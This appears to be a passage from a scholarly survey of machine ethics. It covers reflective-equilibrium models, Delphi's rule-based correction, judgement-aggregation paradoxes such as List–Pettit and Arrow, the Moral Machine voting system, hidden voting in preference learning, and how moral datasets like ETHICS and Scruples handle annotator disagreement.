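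Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants on a much larger range of starting points and weights. Their chapter *Consistency* reports that the original model removed contradictions from inconsistent starting commitments only about half the time. The resulting commitments were consistent in 49.9% of the best states and in 45.7% of the states where the process ended. When the starting commitments were consistent, about 95% of the best states were also consistent, but in the other 5% or so the revisions had introduced a contradiction.

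These results are possible because the model requires only the theory to be consistent. Account favours commitments that fit the theory, while faithfulness favours keeping the initial commitments. In the variants with linear rather than quadratic penalties, the commitments always ended up consistent if account had more weight than faithfulness. If it had less, a person who started with a contradiction never got rid of it. Freivogel and Cacean draw no general conclusion about how well the models perform, because so much depends on the weights and the number of sentences.

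A stricter definition of equilibrium can guarantee consistency. *Probabilifying reflective equilibrium* (2024) gives a probabilistic account in which the claims a person accepts in equilibrium are always consistent and include everything that follows from them. But this definition doesn't show how people with inconsistent judgements would reach equilibrium, or that they would all reach the same one.

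*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) simulated a community in which every individual was certain to reach equilibrium and deliberated under many constraints. The community still seldom converged on a small number of equilibria. So even if each of the 100 people in the survey became perfectly consistent, they could split 60 to 40.

### Objections to reflective equilibrium

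Richard Brandt thought the method too conservative, because someone who starts with prejudices and makes them coherent still ends up with prejudices. He also argued that coherence gives no one a reason to hold a set of beliefs unless some of them were already credible for another reason. Beisbart and colleagues reply that the method's conservatism depends on the weight given to faithfulness, which a user can reduce.

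Giving less weight to faithfulness to the starting judgements invites the opposite objection, that the method is too permissive to be useful, which Beisbart and colleagues associate with Peter Singer among others. In their model, if faithfulness has no weight, the starting judgements have no effect on which state is best. Any theory with a single principle then gets a perfect score, provided the person accepts exactly what it implies. "Cruel lies are not wrong" would score as well as "kindness comes first". Faithfulness needs some weight to rule this out, but the judgements don't determine how much. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the right weights are part of the method, depend on the topic, or are up to the person who uses it.

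Singer also distrusts the method because he thinks that many moral intuitions are products of evolution and upbringing, so a theory gains no support from matching them. He does not object to wide reflective equilibrium if it allows a person to reject all her intuitions, but then it gives her little guidance on how to proceed. A defender can answer that the wide version takes arguments against intuitions into account as background theories. The woman who distrusted her own view of lying wives had a small-scale argument of this kind, and it changed her mind about one judgement without discrediting the rest.

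Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone who starts from the considered judgement that people are occasionally required to kill at random. He could follow the method without a mistake and end with a coherent theory that requires random killing. If we say he should not have started there, then much of the justification takes place before the method begins. Rawls's condition that other competent judges agree would exclude his starting judgement, but it would not have excluded a judgement in favour of slavery when nearly everyone who counted as competent shared it.

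Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that the alternatives also need a starting point. Some foundationalists treat certain moral beliefs as fixed and fit everything else to them. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that in reflective equilibrium, beliefs at every level are open to revision. A foundationalist still has to say why she chose her fixed beliefs, probably by reflecting on what seems right. This is a fair point against rival methods, but it doesn't show that someone who has reached equilibrium is right. For a model builder, the method is best seen as a way to find contradictions and decide openly what to give up, and it cannot make up for bad starting judgements that everyone shares.

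### Delphi with rules and corrections

Jiang and colleagues built two extensions of Delphi to let principles correct its judgements.

Delphi+ adds training data on topics where the original made mistakes. The team selected 78,131 questions that visitors had asked on the public website. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race and 30,000 other social identities such as religion or nationality. At least three annotators saw each question with Delphi's answer and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. On the human-rights test, the error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. When the statements were about what rights people *should* have, it fell from 0.2% to 0.1%. The researchers say this approximates a top-down method, since they chose the topics with justice in mind. But the program still learned only from people's answers, so the correction works only where the annotators already hold the right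 principle.

When someone enters a situation, the hybrid system paraphrases it, splits it into parts, and asks Delphi about each. It also applies rules based on ten explicit principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", and uses another language model to infer which are relevant. The results form a graph. Each node is a judgement (positive, neutral or negative), and a line joins any two judgements that violate a logical constraint, for example because they differ on two versions of the same situation.

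The system then has to decide which judgements to keep. This is a version of MAX-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many logical conditions as possible when it may be impossible to satisfy them all. Let xᵢ be 1 if the system keeps judgement *i* and 0 if it drops it. Jiang and colleagues choose the values that maximise

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ.

The first sum is the total weight of the judgements the system keeps. Delphi's answers about the whole situation and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while its answers about parts of the situation and the judgements from rules have a weight of 1. The second sum counts the conflicting pairs in which the system has dropped at least one judgement. The verdict is decided by a majority vote among the remaining judgements.

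Suppose the system has three judgements about the lie:

- Delphi's answer to "lying to your wife to protect her feelings" is "okay" (weight 3).
- Its answer to "telling your wife a lie so as not to hurt her" is also "okay" (weight 3).
- The rule against deceiving people makes the lie "wrong" (weight 1).

The rule conflicts with both of Delphi's answers. Keeping all three judgements scores 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, since it removes no conflicts. Dropping the rule scores 3 + 3 for the remaining judgements, plus 2 for the two conflicts removed, for a total of 8. Dropping one of Delphi's answers scores 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and dropping both scores 1 + 2 = 3. Dropping the rule scores highest, so the system drops it and permits the lie.

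It does not always remove a contradiction. Suppose that Delphi had answered "wrong" to the paraphrase. Its two answers would then conflict with each other, and the first would also conflict with the rule. Keeping everything would still score 7, and so would dropping only the rule. Dropping the first answer would remove both conflicts but score only 4 + 2 = 6, and dropping the second would score 4 + 1 = 5. Both options that score 7 keep Delphi's two answers, although they are opposite verdicts on the same lie. With these weights, dropping an answer of weight 3 raises the score only if it removes more than three conflicts. Any remaining contradiction is left to the majority vote, which here would produce "wrong" if the system kept the rule and a tie if it didn't.

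Jiang and colleagues tested the hybrid on emotionally and morally charged questions from visitors that were difficult for Delphi, similar to "performing genocide if it creates jobs". The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on these adversarial cases and 2.0% less accurate on a sample from the Norm Bank. Both figures measure agreement with annotators, so they don't show whether the hybrid's verdicts on different cases are more consistent with one another. The system solves a separate graph for each situation, so no line connects the husband's lie with his wife's.

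The graph lets people see which judgements the hybrid kept and which it dropped, and change a rule they disagree with. But the hybrid cannot revise its own rules, as the woman did when she changed her principle after thinking about the doctor. If the hybrid drops the rule against deception in this case, it will use the same rule again in the next one.

### Learning principles from agreed cases

GenEth, developed by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, revises its principles as cases come in. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, explain that GenEth starts from a set of duties in the style of Ross. For each case, ethicists say how far each possible act satisfies or violates each duty and which act is preferable. The program then produces a principle using inductive logic programming, a technique for finding general rules that fit a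 set of examples.

Suppose the duties are honesty and preventing harm. The ethicists say that lying about the haircut is 2 points better than the truth at preventing harm and 2 points worse on honesty, and they prefer the lie. The doctor's lie is also 2 points better at preventing harm but 4 points worse on honesty, and they prefer the truth. The program could learn the rule "choose an act that is at least 2 points better at preventing harm, if it is no more than 2 points worse on honesty". If a third case had the same scores as the haircut case but the ethicists preferred the truth, no principle based only on these scores could fit both cases. The builders would have to add a duty, use a finer scale, or reject one of the judgements.

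The Andersons handle disagreement by training GenEth on cases where ethicists agree, much as Rawls restricted himself to stable judgements. Kim and colleagues object that experts disagree notoriously often and that research has found their intuitions to be much like other people's. They add that checking whether experts tend to be right would require another way to identify correct principles, which would make the experts unnecessary. These objections apply less to a more modest use of GenEth, which is to show what the ethicists' judgements about easy cases have in common, provided those judgements are right. A user still has to decide whether the resulting principle should extend to the lie, where the ethicists may not agree.

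### Inconsistent precedents

Judges in common-law courts follow earlier decisions, even though these sometimes conflict. Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty have proposed building moral knowledge for machines in a similar way, case by case. In Horty's model of precedent, a decision records the facts, the outcome and the reason for it. The decision also gives the reason for the winning side priority over the reasons for the losing side. As long as the precedents are consistent, a later judge may decide a new case in any way that does not reverse an established priority.

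Canavotto has extended this approach to precedents that already conflict. A new decision then only has to avoid adding a new conflict. Suppose one judge permitted a lie told to spare someone pain, because sparing pain outranked honesty, and another forbade a similar lie because honesty outranked sparing pain. A third judge forbade a lie told for money because honesty outranked profit. The next judge must still forbid a lie told for money, since permitting it would put profit above honesty and create a new conflict. But the next judge may permit or forbid a lie told to spare someone pain, because the precedents already include both priorities.

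A model built on this principle can accept contradictory judgements and give definite verdicts on matters the contradiction does not affect. Like Horty's logic, it needs people's reasons as well as their answers. It is also vulnerable to eccentric judgements. If even one person permitted a lie for money and gave profit as the reason, the model would contain both priorities and no longer forbid such lies, however many people had condemned them.

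## Does voting on moral judgements give consistent results?

Unlike Canavotto's model, a majority vote does not let one eccentric judge undo a prohibition that everyone else supports. It also cannot produce contradictory results on a single question, such as whether the lie is wrong, but it can when people vote on several connected questions.

### Consistent judges and an inconsistent majority

Three judges consider a broken promise. They agree that breaking it was wrong if and only if the promise was still binding and breaking it did harm.

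| | Still binding? | Did harm? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the principle correctly, yet a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This can happen because A and B accept the first condition, A and C accept the second, and only A accepts both.

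Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with several judges, who might have to decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant breached it. They called it the doctrinal paradox. The general version is called the discursive dilemma, and *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier forms of it to works from 1922 and 1952.

### The List–Pettit theorem

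Replacing majority rule with another rule will not necessarily help. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, consider rules that meet three conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for any combination of individual judgements, as long as each person's own judgements are rational.
- **Anonymity.** If people swap views with each other, the result stays the same.
- **Systematicity.** The collective answer on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

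A set of judgements is "rational" here if it is complete (it includes each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never includes both) and deductively closed (it includes whatever follows from its members). List and Pettit prove that if at least two people vote on P, on Q, on "P and Q" and on the negation of "P and Q", no rule that meets the three conditions always produces a rational collective set.

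The three judges are enough to show why. Let P be "the promise was binding", Q "breaking it did harm" and W "breaking it was wrong", which these judges treat as equivalent to "P and Q". Anonymity and systematicity together require the rule to treat propositions with the same number of supporters alike. P, Q and "not W" have two supporters each, so the rule must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, P and Q imply W, which contradicts "not W". If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept W, but W implies P, which it did not accept. For a larger odd number of judges, one can add pairs in which one judge accepts both P and Q and the other rejects both. For an even number, List and Pettit construct a case in which exactly half the judges accept W, so that W and its negation have equal support.

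None of this affects an isolated question. In a companion paper, List and Pettit cite Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, for a choice between two options, majority voting is the only rule that satisfies a short list of attractive conditions, including equal weight for every vote. But a moral model has to answer many questions, and its principles connect them. These connections need not come from the word "and". *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) proves a similar result for judgements formed by repeatedly applying one modal operator, such as "necessarily", to a single sentence. "Required" is also a modal operator, although the proof uses a cyclic structure that a deontic logic need not have.

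### What each escape costs

| Rule | Result for the broken promise | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the conditions and deduce the rest | Wrong | Systematicity |
| Vote only on the conclusion | Not wrong | A collective view of the conditions |
| Require more than two thirds | No answer to any question | Completeness |
| Pick the nearest consistent set | A three-way tie | Systematicity |

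Voting on the conditions gives the model reasons for its verdict that it can apply to other promises. But it can produce a verdict that nobody accepts. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each thinks the sacrifice is justified only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss is bearable, and each rejects a different one of these conditions. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, but each condition passes by two votes to one, so a vote on the conditions approves it. People may also disagree about which propositions are the conditions. Someone who is surer that the promise-breaker did nothing wrong than that the promise had lapsed will use the verdict to infer that it had lapsed.

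Voting on the conclusion follows what most judges think of the act. The survey on lying was such a vote, because it asked only for a verdict. Voting this way gives the model no collective reason for the verdict, and so little guidance about the next case. If the builder also wants a reason, she has to reject a condition that most judges accept.

List and Pettit report that voting on *k* questions is guaranteed to give consistent results if each accepted answer needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the voters. Fewer than 1/k of the voters then oppose each accepted answer, so even combined, the opponents cannot include every voter. At least one voter therefore accepts all the answers, and since that voter's views are consistent, so is the collective set. With three questions, the threshold is two thirds. With 100 connected questions, it is 99%, which in practice means that the model would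 leave nearly every disputed question unanswered.

Researchers have also studied distance-based rules, which choose the consistent set of answers that overrules the fewest individual answers. Adopting judge A's answers would overrule two of B's and two of C's, four in total. Adopting B's or C's would also overrule four, and denying both conditions would overrule five, so the three judges' positions tie. If 34 people held A's position and 33 held each of the others, A's would win and the act would count as wrong, although 66 of the 100 people deny that it is. The builder could also count an overruled verdict as twice as bad as an overruled condition. With three judges, A's position would then score six points and B's and C's five each, so the act would not count as wrong. The builder has to choose these weights, because the judges' answers don't determine them.

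List and Pettit mention two other ways to avoid inconsistent results. One is to give somebody the authority to decide, which a group of equals may not accept. The other is for people's views to converge until the people can be ordered along a single line, say from strict to lenient, so that those who answer yes to any given question are all at one end. A, B and C cannot be ordered this way, but when a group can be, a majority vote always matches the views of the person in the middle, which are consistent.

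### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

People who rank options instead of judging propositions face a similar problem. Suppose the husband can tell the truth, lie or change the subject, and three people rank these as follows:

- truth, lie, change the subject
- lie, change the subject, truth
- change the subject, truth, lie

Two of the three prefer the truth to the lie, two prefer the lie to changing the subject, and two prefer changing the subject to the truth. This is a Condorcet cycle, so whichever option a model recommends, a majority prefers another.

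Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can satisfy three conditions together, if the rule must work for every possible set of individual rankings. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) lists these conditions. The Pareto principle requires the collective ranking to put one option above another if everyone does. The independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the collective order of two options to depend only on how individuals order those two. Non-dictatorship requires that no single person's ranking always prevails. The theorem does not apply to a choice between two options, or to rules that use information about how strongly people prefer one option to another.

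A common way to avoid cycles is the Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. However, the Borda count breaks the independence condition. Suppose 60 people prefer the truth to a lie and 40 prefer the lie, so the truth wins. Now add a clumsier version of the lie, which everyone ranks just below the original. The truth gets two points from each of the 60, or 120. The original lie gets one point from each of the 60 and two from each of the 40, or 140, and wins. The winner has changed even though everyone still ranks the truth and the original lie in the same order, and 60 people still prefer the truth to both lies.

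### A voting system for self-driving cars

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system from choices made on Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The dataset contains 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each.

The researchers described each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many people of each type would die and whether they were crossing legally. For each visitor, they then estimated a list of weights, β, one for each number. In their model, the probability that a visitor chooses outcome x over outcome z is

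P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. They averaged the weights of all 1.3 million people. In a new dilemma, the system uses these averages to score each outcome and picks the highest. They intended it only for crashes that the car cannot avoid and where the law does not settle what to do.

The averaged model gives each outcome a fixed score, so it cannot produce a cycle, and removing an option never reverses the order of the others. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring outcome would be an acceptable winner under any voting rule, such as the Borda count, that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. The choice of rule could still matter for people's actual votes, because the theorem is about votes drawn from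 the averaged model. In that model, people's disagreements have already been reduced to random noise around one set of scores.

Suppose, for example, that 60 people favour outcome x with a score difference of 1, so that each would choose it 84% of the time, while 40 people oppose it with a difference of −2 and would each choose it only 2% of the time. In a vote, x would get about 51%, but the system rejects it because the average difference is (60 − 80)/100 = −0.2. Averaging gives more influence to people whose answers are more predictable, whether or not they have thought harder about the matter.

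Noothigattu and colleagues checked how often averaging changes the result. In 3,000 test cases, they compared the system's choice with the Borda winner among rankings sampled from individual visitors' models. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures depend on the individual models being accurate. In simulations with ten features, models fitted to 30 answers per voter picked the same winner as the true preferences 84.3% of the time, and models fitted to 100 answers did so 92.4% of the time. Real visitors gave far fewer answers, about scenarios with more features. The researchers expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out.

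They conclude that the system can arguably make "credible" decisions. Kim and colleagues object that nobody has shown that credible decisions are ethical.

The system's consistency also disadvantages minorities. If 60 people want to favour passengers and 40 want to favour pedestrians equally strongly, the 60 win every dilemma decided by this feature. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) studies the averaging step in isolation, assuming that people can report their weights directly. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses Moral Machine data, but treats each country's model as a voter and applies rules designed to divide a long series of decisions in proportion to support. Under a proportional rule, the 40 would get their way in roughly 40% of the dilemmas. But if the same dilemma came up repeatedly, the model would sometimes favour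 the passengers and sometimes the pedestrians, which violates same-case consistency.

### The hidden vote in preference learning

Developers of language models also combine conflicting opinions, often without calling it voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a program learns to give higher reward scores to the answers people are more likely to prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

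The usual method assumes that one set of scores explains all the comparisons, but annotators differ in ways the data do not record. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such differences "hidden context" and show that the learned scores then rank answers as a Borda count would. If the 100 people above compared each pair of the truth, the lie and the clumsier lie equally often, the program would give the lie the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of this kind implicitly contains a collective decision rule.

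The Borda count also pays little attention to how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues express this by writing the score of an answer *a* as

E[g(u(a, z))],

the average over hidden contexts *z* of some function *g* of the answer's utility *u* to people in that context. For expected utility, *g* leaves the number unchanged. For the Borda count, *g* replaces it with the proportion of alternatives that have lower utility in that context, so an answer that is vastly better than the rest scores no more than one that is slightly better.

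Their example is a chatbot that advises students. Information about Pell Grants, which the US government gives to students from low-income families, matters a great deal to a minority and is a slight nuisance to everyone else. Suppose it is worth 10 to each of 20 students and −1 to each of 80. The total is 200 − 80 = 120 in favour of including it, but if the students vote between an answer with the information and one without it, they reject it 80 to 20. Whether the learned scores are a mistake depends on whether a minority's strong interest should outweigh a majority's weak one.

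The comparison with voting also has limits. In an election, the candidates are fixed in advance. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports Dai and Fleisig's observation that a language model has a vast range of possible outputs and changes while people are still comparing them.

### Adding or multiplying

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so a rule that uses numerical benefits can avoid it, but the builder still has to decide how to combine the numbers. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compares two methods. The utilitarian sum adds each group's benefit, weighted by the group's size. The Nash product multiplies the benefits, each raised to the power of the group's size, and the researchers treat it as a model of what the groups might agree on.

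In one of their scenarios, one proposal saves three equal groups $1, $101 and $101 on medical visits, and another saves each group $51. The utilitarian method adds the savings, giving $203 and $153, so it selects the first proposal. With equal weights, the Nash method multiplies them, giving 10,201 and 132,651, so it selects the second.

Moore and colleagues asked people in the United States to choose the "best compromise" in such scenarios. Four groups of 102 participants saw either the text alone or the text with one or both of two charts. Where the two methods disagreed, participants who saw only the text chose the Nash option in 116 of 216 answers (54%) and the utilitarian option in 37 (17%). Participants who also saw a chart in which the utilitarian option covered the largest area, which should have helped that option, chose the Nash option in 165 of 216 answers (76%). The charts seem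 to have helped people understand the task. Without them, people picked the proposal favoured by both methods only 42% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

The result is strong evidence about what Americans consider a good compromise, but weaker evidence about how to combine moral judgements. The word "compromise" suggests that every group should get something, and people might have answered differently if the researchers had asked which proposal was right. The benefits were also amounts of money, time or years of life, and it is unclear what the corresponding numbers would be for people who think a lie is wrong.

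The product has a mathematical advantage over the sum when people's benefits have no common unit. If we multiply the first group's figures by 100, the sums become 302 and 5,202, which reverses the utilitarian choice. The equal proposal still has the higher product, because both products grow by the same factor.

Moore and colleagues estimate that the methods disagree in 0.7% of cases from Moral Machine but in 15% of cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a system that lists the values for and against an action and adds up their weights.

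### Does voting avoid moral choices?

Baum and Slavkovik argue that social aggregation, which combines people's views, only relocates moral choices. Voting appeals to developers partly because it seems to free them from choosing a moral theory, but someone must still decide whose views count, how to elicit and weigh them, and which rule to use. These decisions affect the verdict and need a moral justification, but they are easy to overlook inside a trained model.

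They compare this with moral aggregation, which combines the considerations that bear on an act. In their example, a program decides whether to remove a post with a historic war photograph of a naked child. They count two considerations in favour of keeping the post and one against. For removing it, they count one in favour and one against. If an option needs at least two considerations in its favour, only keeping the post is permissible. If a single consideration against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible. A designer who counts people's votes instead of considerations still has to make the same kind of choice between rules.

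Even treating voters equally is a moral choice. Baum and Slavkovik point out that a person's background may make her view especially relevant, and that some matters should be left to the individual. For example, someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want her own phone to block it, whatever other users think.

Vincent Conitzer and co-authors have argued for aggregation. An early position paper, which Noothigattu and colleagues quote, suggests that combined views may be morally better than any one person's because individual mistakes cancel out. This relies on the same assumptions as Condorcet's jury theorem. A second paper, from 2024, argues that social choice theory should guide how developers handle diverse feedback. According to Baum and Slavkovik, it emphasises properties such as strategy-proofness (nobody gains by misreporting their views) and independence of clones (near-copies of an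 option do not affect the result).

These properties support a partial reply to Baum and Slavkovik. People who disagree about the husband's lie can agree that adding a clumsier version of it should not decide the outcome, and Baum and Slavkovik call clone independence relatively uncontroversial. Moving a moral choice from one question to another is therefore useful when people disagree less about the new question. But clone independence does not help designers choose between voting on the conditions and voting on the conclusion, which gave opposite verdicts on the broken promise. Baum and Slavkovik do not reject social aggregation, but want designers to state and defend such choices.

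Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, recommends looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection as fair. He points out that anyone who wants a system to learn values from people's choices must first decide whether to include the choices of sociopaths or fundamentalists. He also notes that many theories treat rights as limits on what a group may do to an individual, regardless of the totals. Under these theories, a majority vote could not override an individual's rights.

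Agreement on principles can make a model's verdicts easier to justify to people who lose a vote, but it does not remove the discursive dilemma. Judges A, B and C already agreed on the principle about promises but disagreed about whether this promise was still binding and whether breaking it did harm, so they would still need a rule for combining their answers.

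## Should a moral dataset keep disagreement or filter it out?

A rule for combining answers can use only the answers the dataset keeps. Some builders drop the cases people disagree on, which leaves a consensus dataset, while others make a pluralistic dataset by recording how many people gave each answer. Two well-known datasets, ETHICS and Scruples, took stories from the same Reddit forum, where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong, but their builders handled disagreement among readers in opposite ways.

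### Removing contested cases

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduces ETHICS, a dataset for measuring whether language models can predict widely shared moral judgements. Its five parts cover justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality, with more than 130,000 examples in total.

The team excluded disagreement at several stages. They asked the crowdworkers who wrote short everyday cases to describe one act that was clearly wrong and another that was not clearly wrong. They also avoided topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. For three of the five parts, five other workers then labelled each example, and the team kept it if at least four agreed. They kept a story from the Reddit forum only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of them were on one side.

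The five-person test is much weaker than the 95% rule. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a case, at least four of five randomly chosen people will still agree about it 42% of the time, and about a fifth of those agreements will be on the minority's answer. Probably few such cases reached the test, since the writers were trying to avoid them. The 95% rule would almost never admit such a case if 100 people voted independently. But the team counted upvotes on comments that gave a judgement, and these votes may not have been independent, because readers can see that a comment is popular before they vote for it.

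These labels hold only under ordinary assumptions. ETHICS labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might do it to save someone. Keeping only clear cases is useful because a model that contradicts a label has probably made a mistake, but a model that judges the husband's lie acceptable may only be agreeing with the 40. Hendrycks and colleagues say the dataset is large enough to test a model's grasp of ethics but too small to teach it.

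They then collected about 1,000 Reddit stories on which each side got between 40% and 60% of the vote, to test how models trained on the clear cases handled unclear ones. A useful model would be less confident about these contested stories than about the clear ones. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that the model is less confident about a randomly chosen contested story than about a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 50%. The best model, RoBERTa, reached 69%, and two others reached 58% and 56%. RoBERTa's accuracy on clear everyday cases was 90.4%.

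This is unsurprising, because when nearly all the labels reflect agreement, training pushes every probability towards 0 or 1, and no training example has 0.6 as the right output. If the model produces 0.6 for a new case, that may be because it hasn't understood the text. The models date from 2019 and 2020, but the problem comes from the labels and would also affect a larger model trained only on them.

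Clean labels don't guarantee same-case consistency either. One model put the probability of clear wrongdoing at 55% for a sentence about advising "Lauren" to be sterilised "to improve the gene pool", but at 46% when the name was "Ruth". With a 50% threshold, changing the name changes the verdict. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, found a related weakness using Moral Stories, one of the datasets in Delphi's Norm Bank. A classifier that scored 99.8% on the original stories fell to as low as 51% after he changed a few words in each to reverse the correct label. Fitzgerald decided the new labels himself, so some of the errors may be disagreements with him, but these are unlikely to explain so large a drop.

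### Keeping the split

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) kept the disagreement that ETHICS removed. It contains 32,766 stories from the forum and 626,714 judgements of them. For each story, it records how many people blamed the story's author, someone else, everybody or nobody, and how many thought they needed more information. In one story, the author shuts the door on a salesman before he can speak, and all seven people who commented blame the salesman. Other stories divide the readers. The dataset counts only comments that replied directly to the story, partly to make the judgements more independent.

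Dilemmas, a separate part of Scruples, has 10,000 pairs of actions, such as telling a mother to keep her toddler quiet in a library, paired with putting parsley on a roommate's eggs. At least five crowdworkers judged which action in each pair was less ethical. The language models of the time did much better on these short pairs than on the full stories, which suggests that they struggled with the stories partly because they had trouble following a complicated narrative.

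Contested cases need a different scoring standard from clear ones. Even an ideal predictor that knew the exact proportion of respondents giving each answer would match a randomly chosen respondent's answer about the husband's lie only 60% of the time. Lourie and colleagues developed a way to estimate this ceiling for a whole dataset from the counts of each answer. When they simulated data like their own, the estimate was within 0.1% of the true ceiling for accuracy.

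They also addressed an ambiguity in a model's probabilities. A prediction of 0.5 could mean that half of the people will choose an answer, or that everybody will choose the same one and the model cannot tell which. To separate the two, they had the model output a positive number for each answer instead of a single set of probabilities. Call these numbers *a* for "wrong" and *b* for "not wrong". The predicted share of people who answer "wrong" is

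a / (a + b),

and the larger a + b is, the surer the model is about that share. The pairs (60, 40) and (0.6, 0.4) both predict 60%. With the first pair, the model expects a split close to 60–40. With the second, it thinks a lopsided split more likely but doesn't know in which direction. The chance that five respondents all give the same answer is about 9% under the first pair and 51% under the second.

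The model can learn this difference only from counts. If the dataset stores one answer per case, the training loss depends only on a / (a + b), so both pairs fit equally well.

The counts in Scruples are often small, however, with a median of eight judgements per story. If 60% of a population would judge an action "wrong", a random sample of eight people would fail to produce a majority for "wrong" about 41% of the time. The judgements also come from people who chose to comment on a Reddit forum between November 2018 and April 2019, so even a large count would describe an unusual population.

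ValuePrism keeps a different kind of conflict, between the values, rights and duties that bear on a single situation. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) built the dataset by using the language model GPT-4 to list them. For the husband's lie, such a list might include honesty, the wife's right to the truth and a duty not to hurt her. People from varied social backgrounds checked samples of the data and judged most of it high quality. Kaleido, a smaller model trained on ValuePrism, produced better lists than GPT-4 and could help explain why people's decisions varied.

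ValuePrism doesn't record how many people hold each value, so it is closer to value pluralism than to a survey of opinion. A single program generated its lists of values, although people checked them.

### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

Whether people disagree also depends on what the builder asks them to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which asks people for their own views, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a view set out in the builder's guidelines. For the lie, a descriptive question is "Do you think this is wrong?" and a prescriptive one is "Is this wrong under the rule that a lie is acceptable if it hides nothing the other person needs to know?"

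They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts. Sixty annotators, divided at random into three groups of 20, labelled every post as hateful or not hateful. The first group gave their personal opinion. The second received detailed guidelines and decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question but saw only a short definition.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
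|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The guidelines accounted for the higher agreement, since annotators given the prescriptive question with only a short definition agreed no more than those asked for their opinions. People who saw the short definition apparently fell back on their own views. The annotators who followed the guidelines may have disagreed about hate speech as much as the others did, so their 93.7% agreement is evidence that the guidelines were clear, but not that people share the view in them.

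Detailed guidelines let a builder get consistent labels without dropping contested cases. ETHICS leaves out cases like the husband's lie, so a model trained on it has to guess about them. A prescriptive dataset can include the lie because its guidelines specify how to label it. The builder then has to defend the guidelines, which Röttger and colleagues count as an advantage because people can read and challenge them. They also admit that choosing the guidelines can exclude minority views, and that no guidelines cover every case.

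Disagreement means something different under each approach. If annotators disagree when applying a rule, somebody has made a mistake or the rule is unclear, and the builder should find out which. If they disagree when giving opinions, they may simply hold different views. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets in the field follow neither approach. Their builders ask vague questions, neither encourage nor discourage personal opinion, and take a majority vote. The result is neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one view.

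### What a model can do with the disagreement

Researchers can train models on a dataset's individual answers in several ways. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) review more than 110 works on the subject and find a shift from treating disagreement as error to predicting it.

The oldest method keeps each person's answer but assumes that every case has one true label. In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate the true labels and each person's error rate together. Answers from people who often disagree with the estimated labels get less weight. This method applies the measurement view of moral judgement and shares its main difficulty. If most respondents have the same prejudice, their estimated error rates will be low and the dissenters' will be high.

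A second method uses soft labels, so the target for the lie is 0.6 for "wrong" and 0.4 for "not wrong" instead of 1 and 0. The program learns the same probability as it would from the 100 separate answers. But soft labels don't record which answers came from the same person. In the broken promise case, the totals were two votes for each condition and one for the conclusion. A researcher would need each judge's set of answers to see that all three were consistent.

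Other models produce a separate output for each annotator. A shared network processes the text, and a small component adjusts the result for each person. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) tried two such adjustments in *Learning Moral Diversity*, using 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for five moral themes, including care, fairness and loyalty. Between three and eight annotators labelled each tweet.

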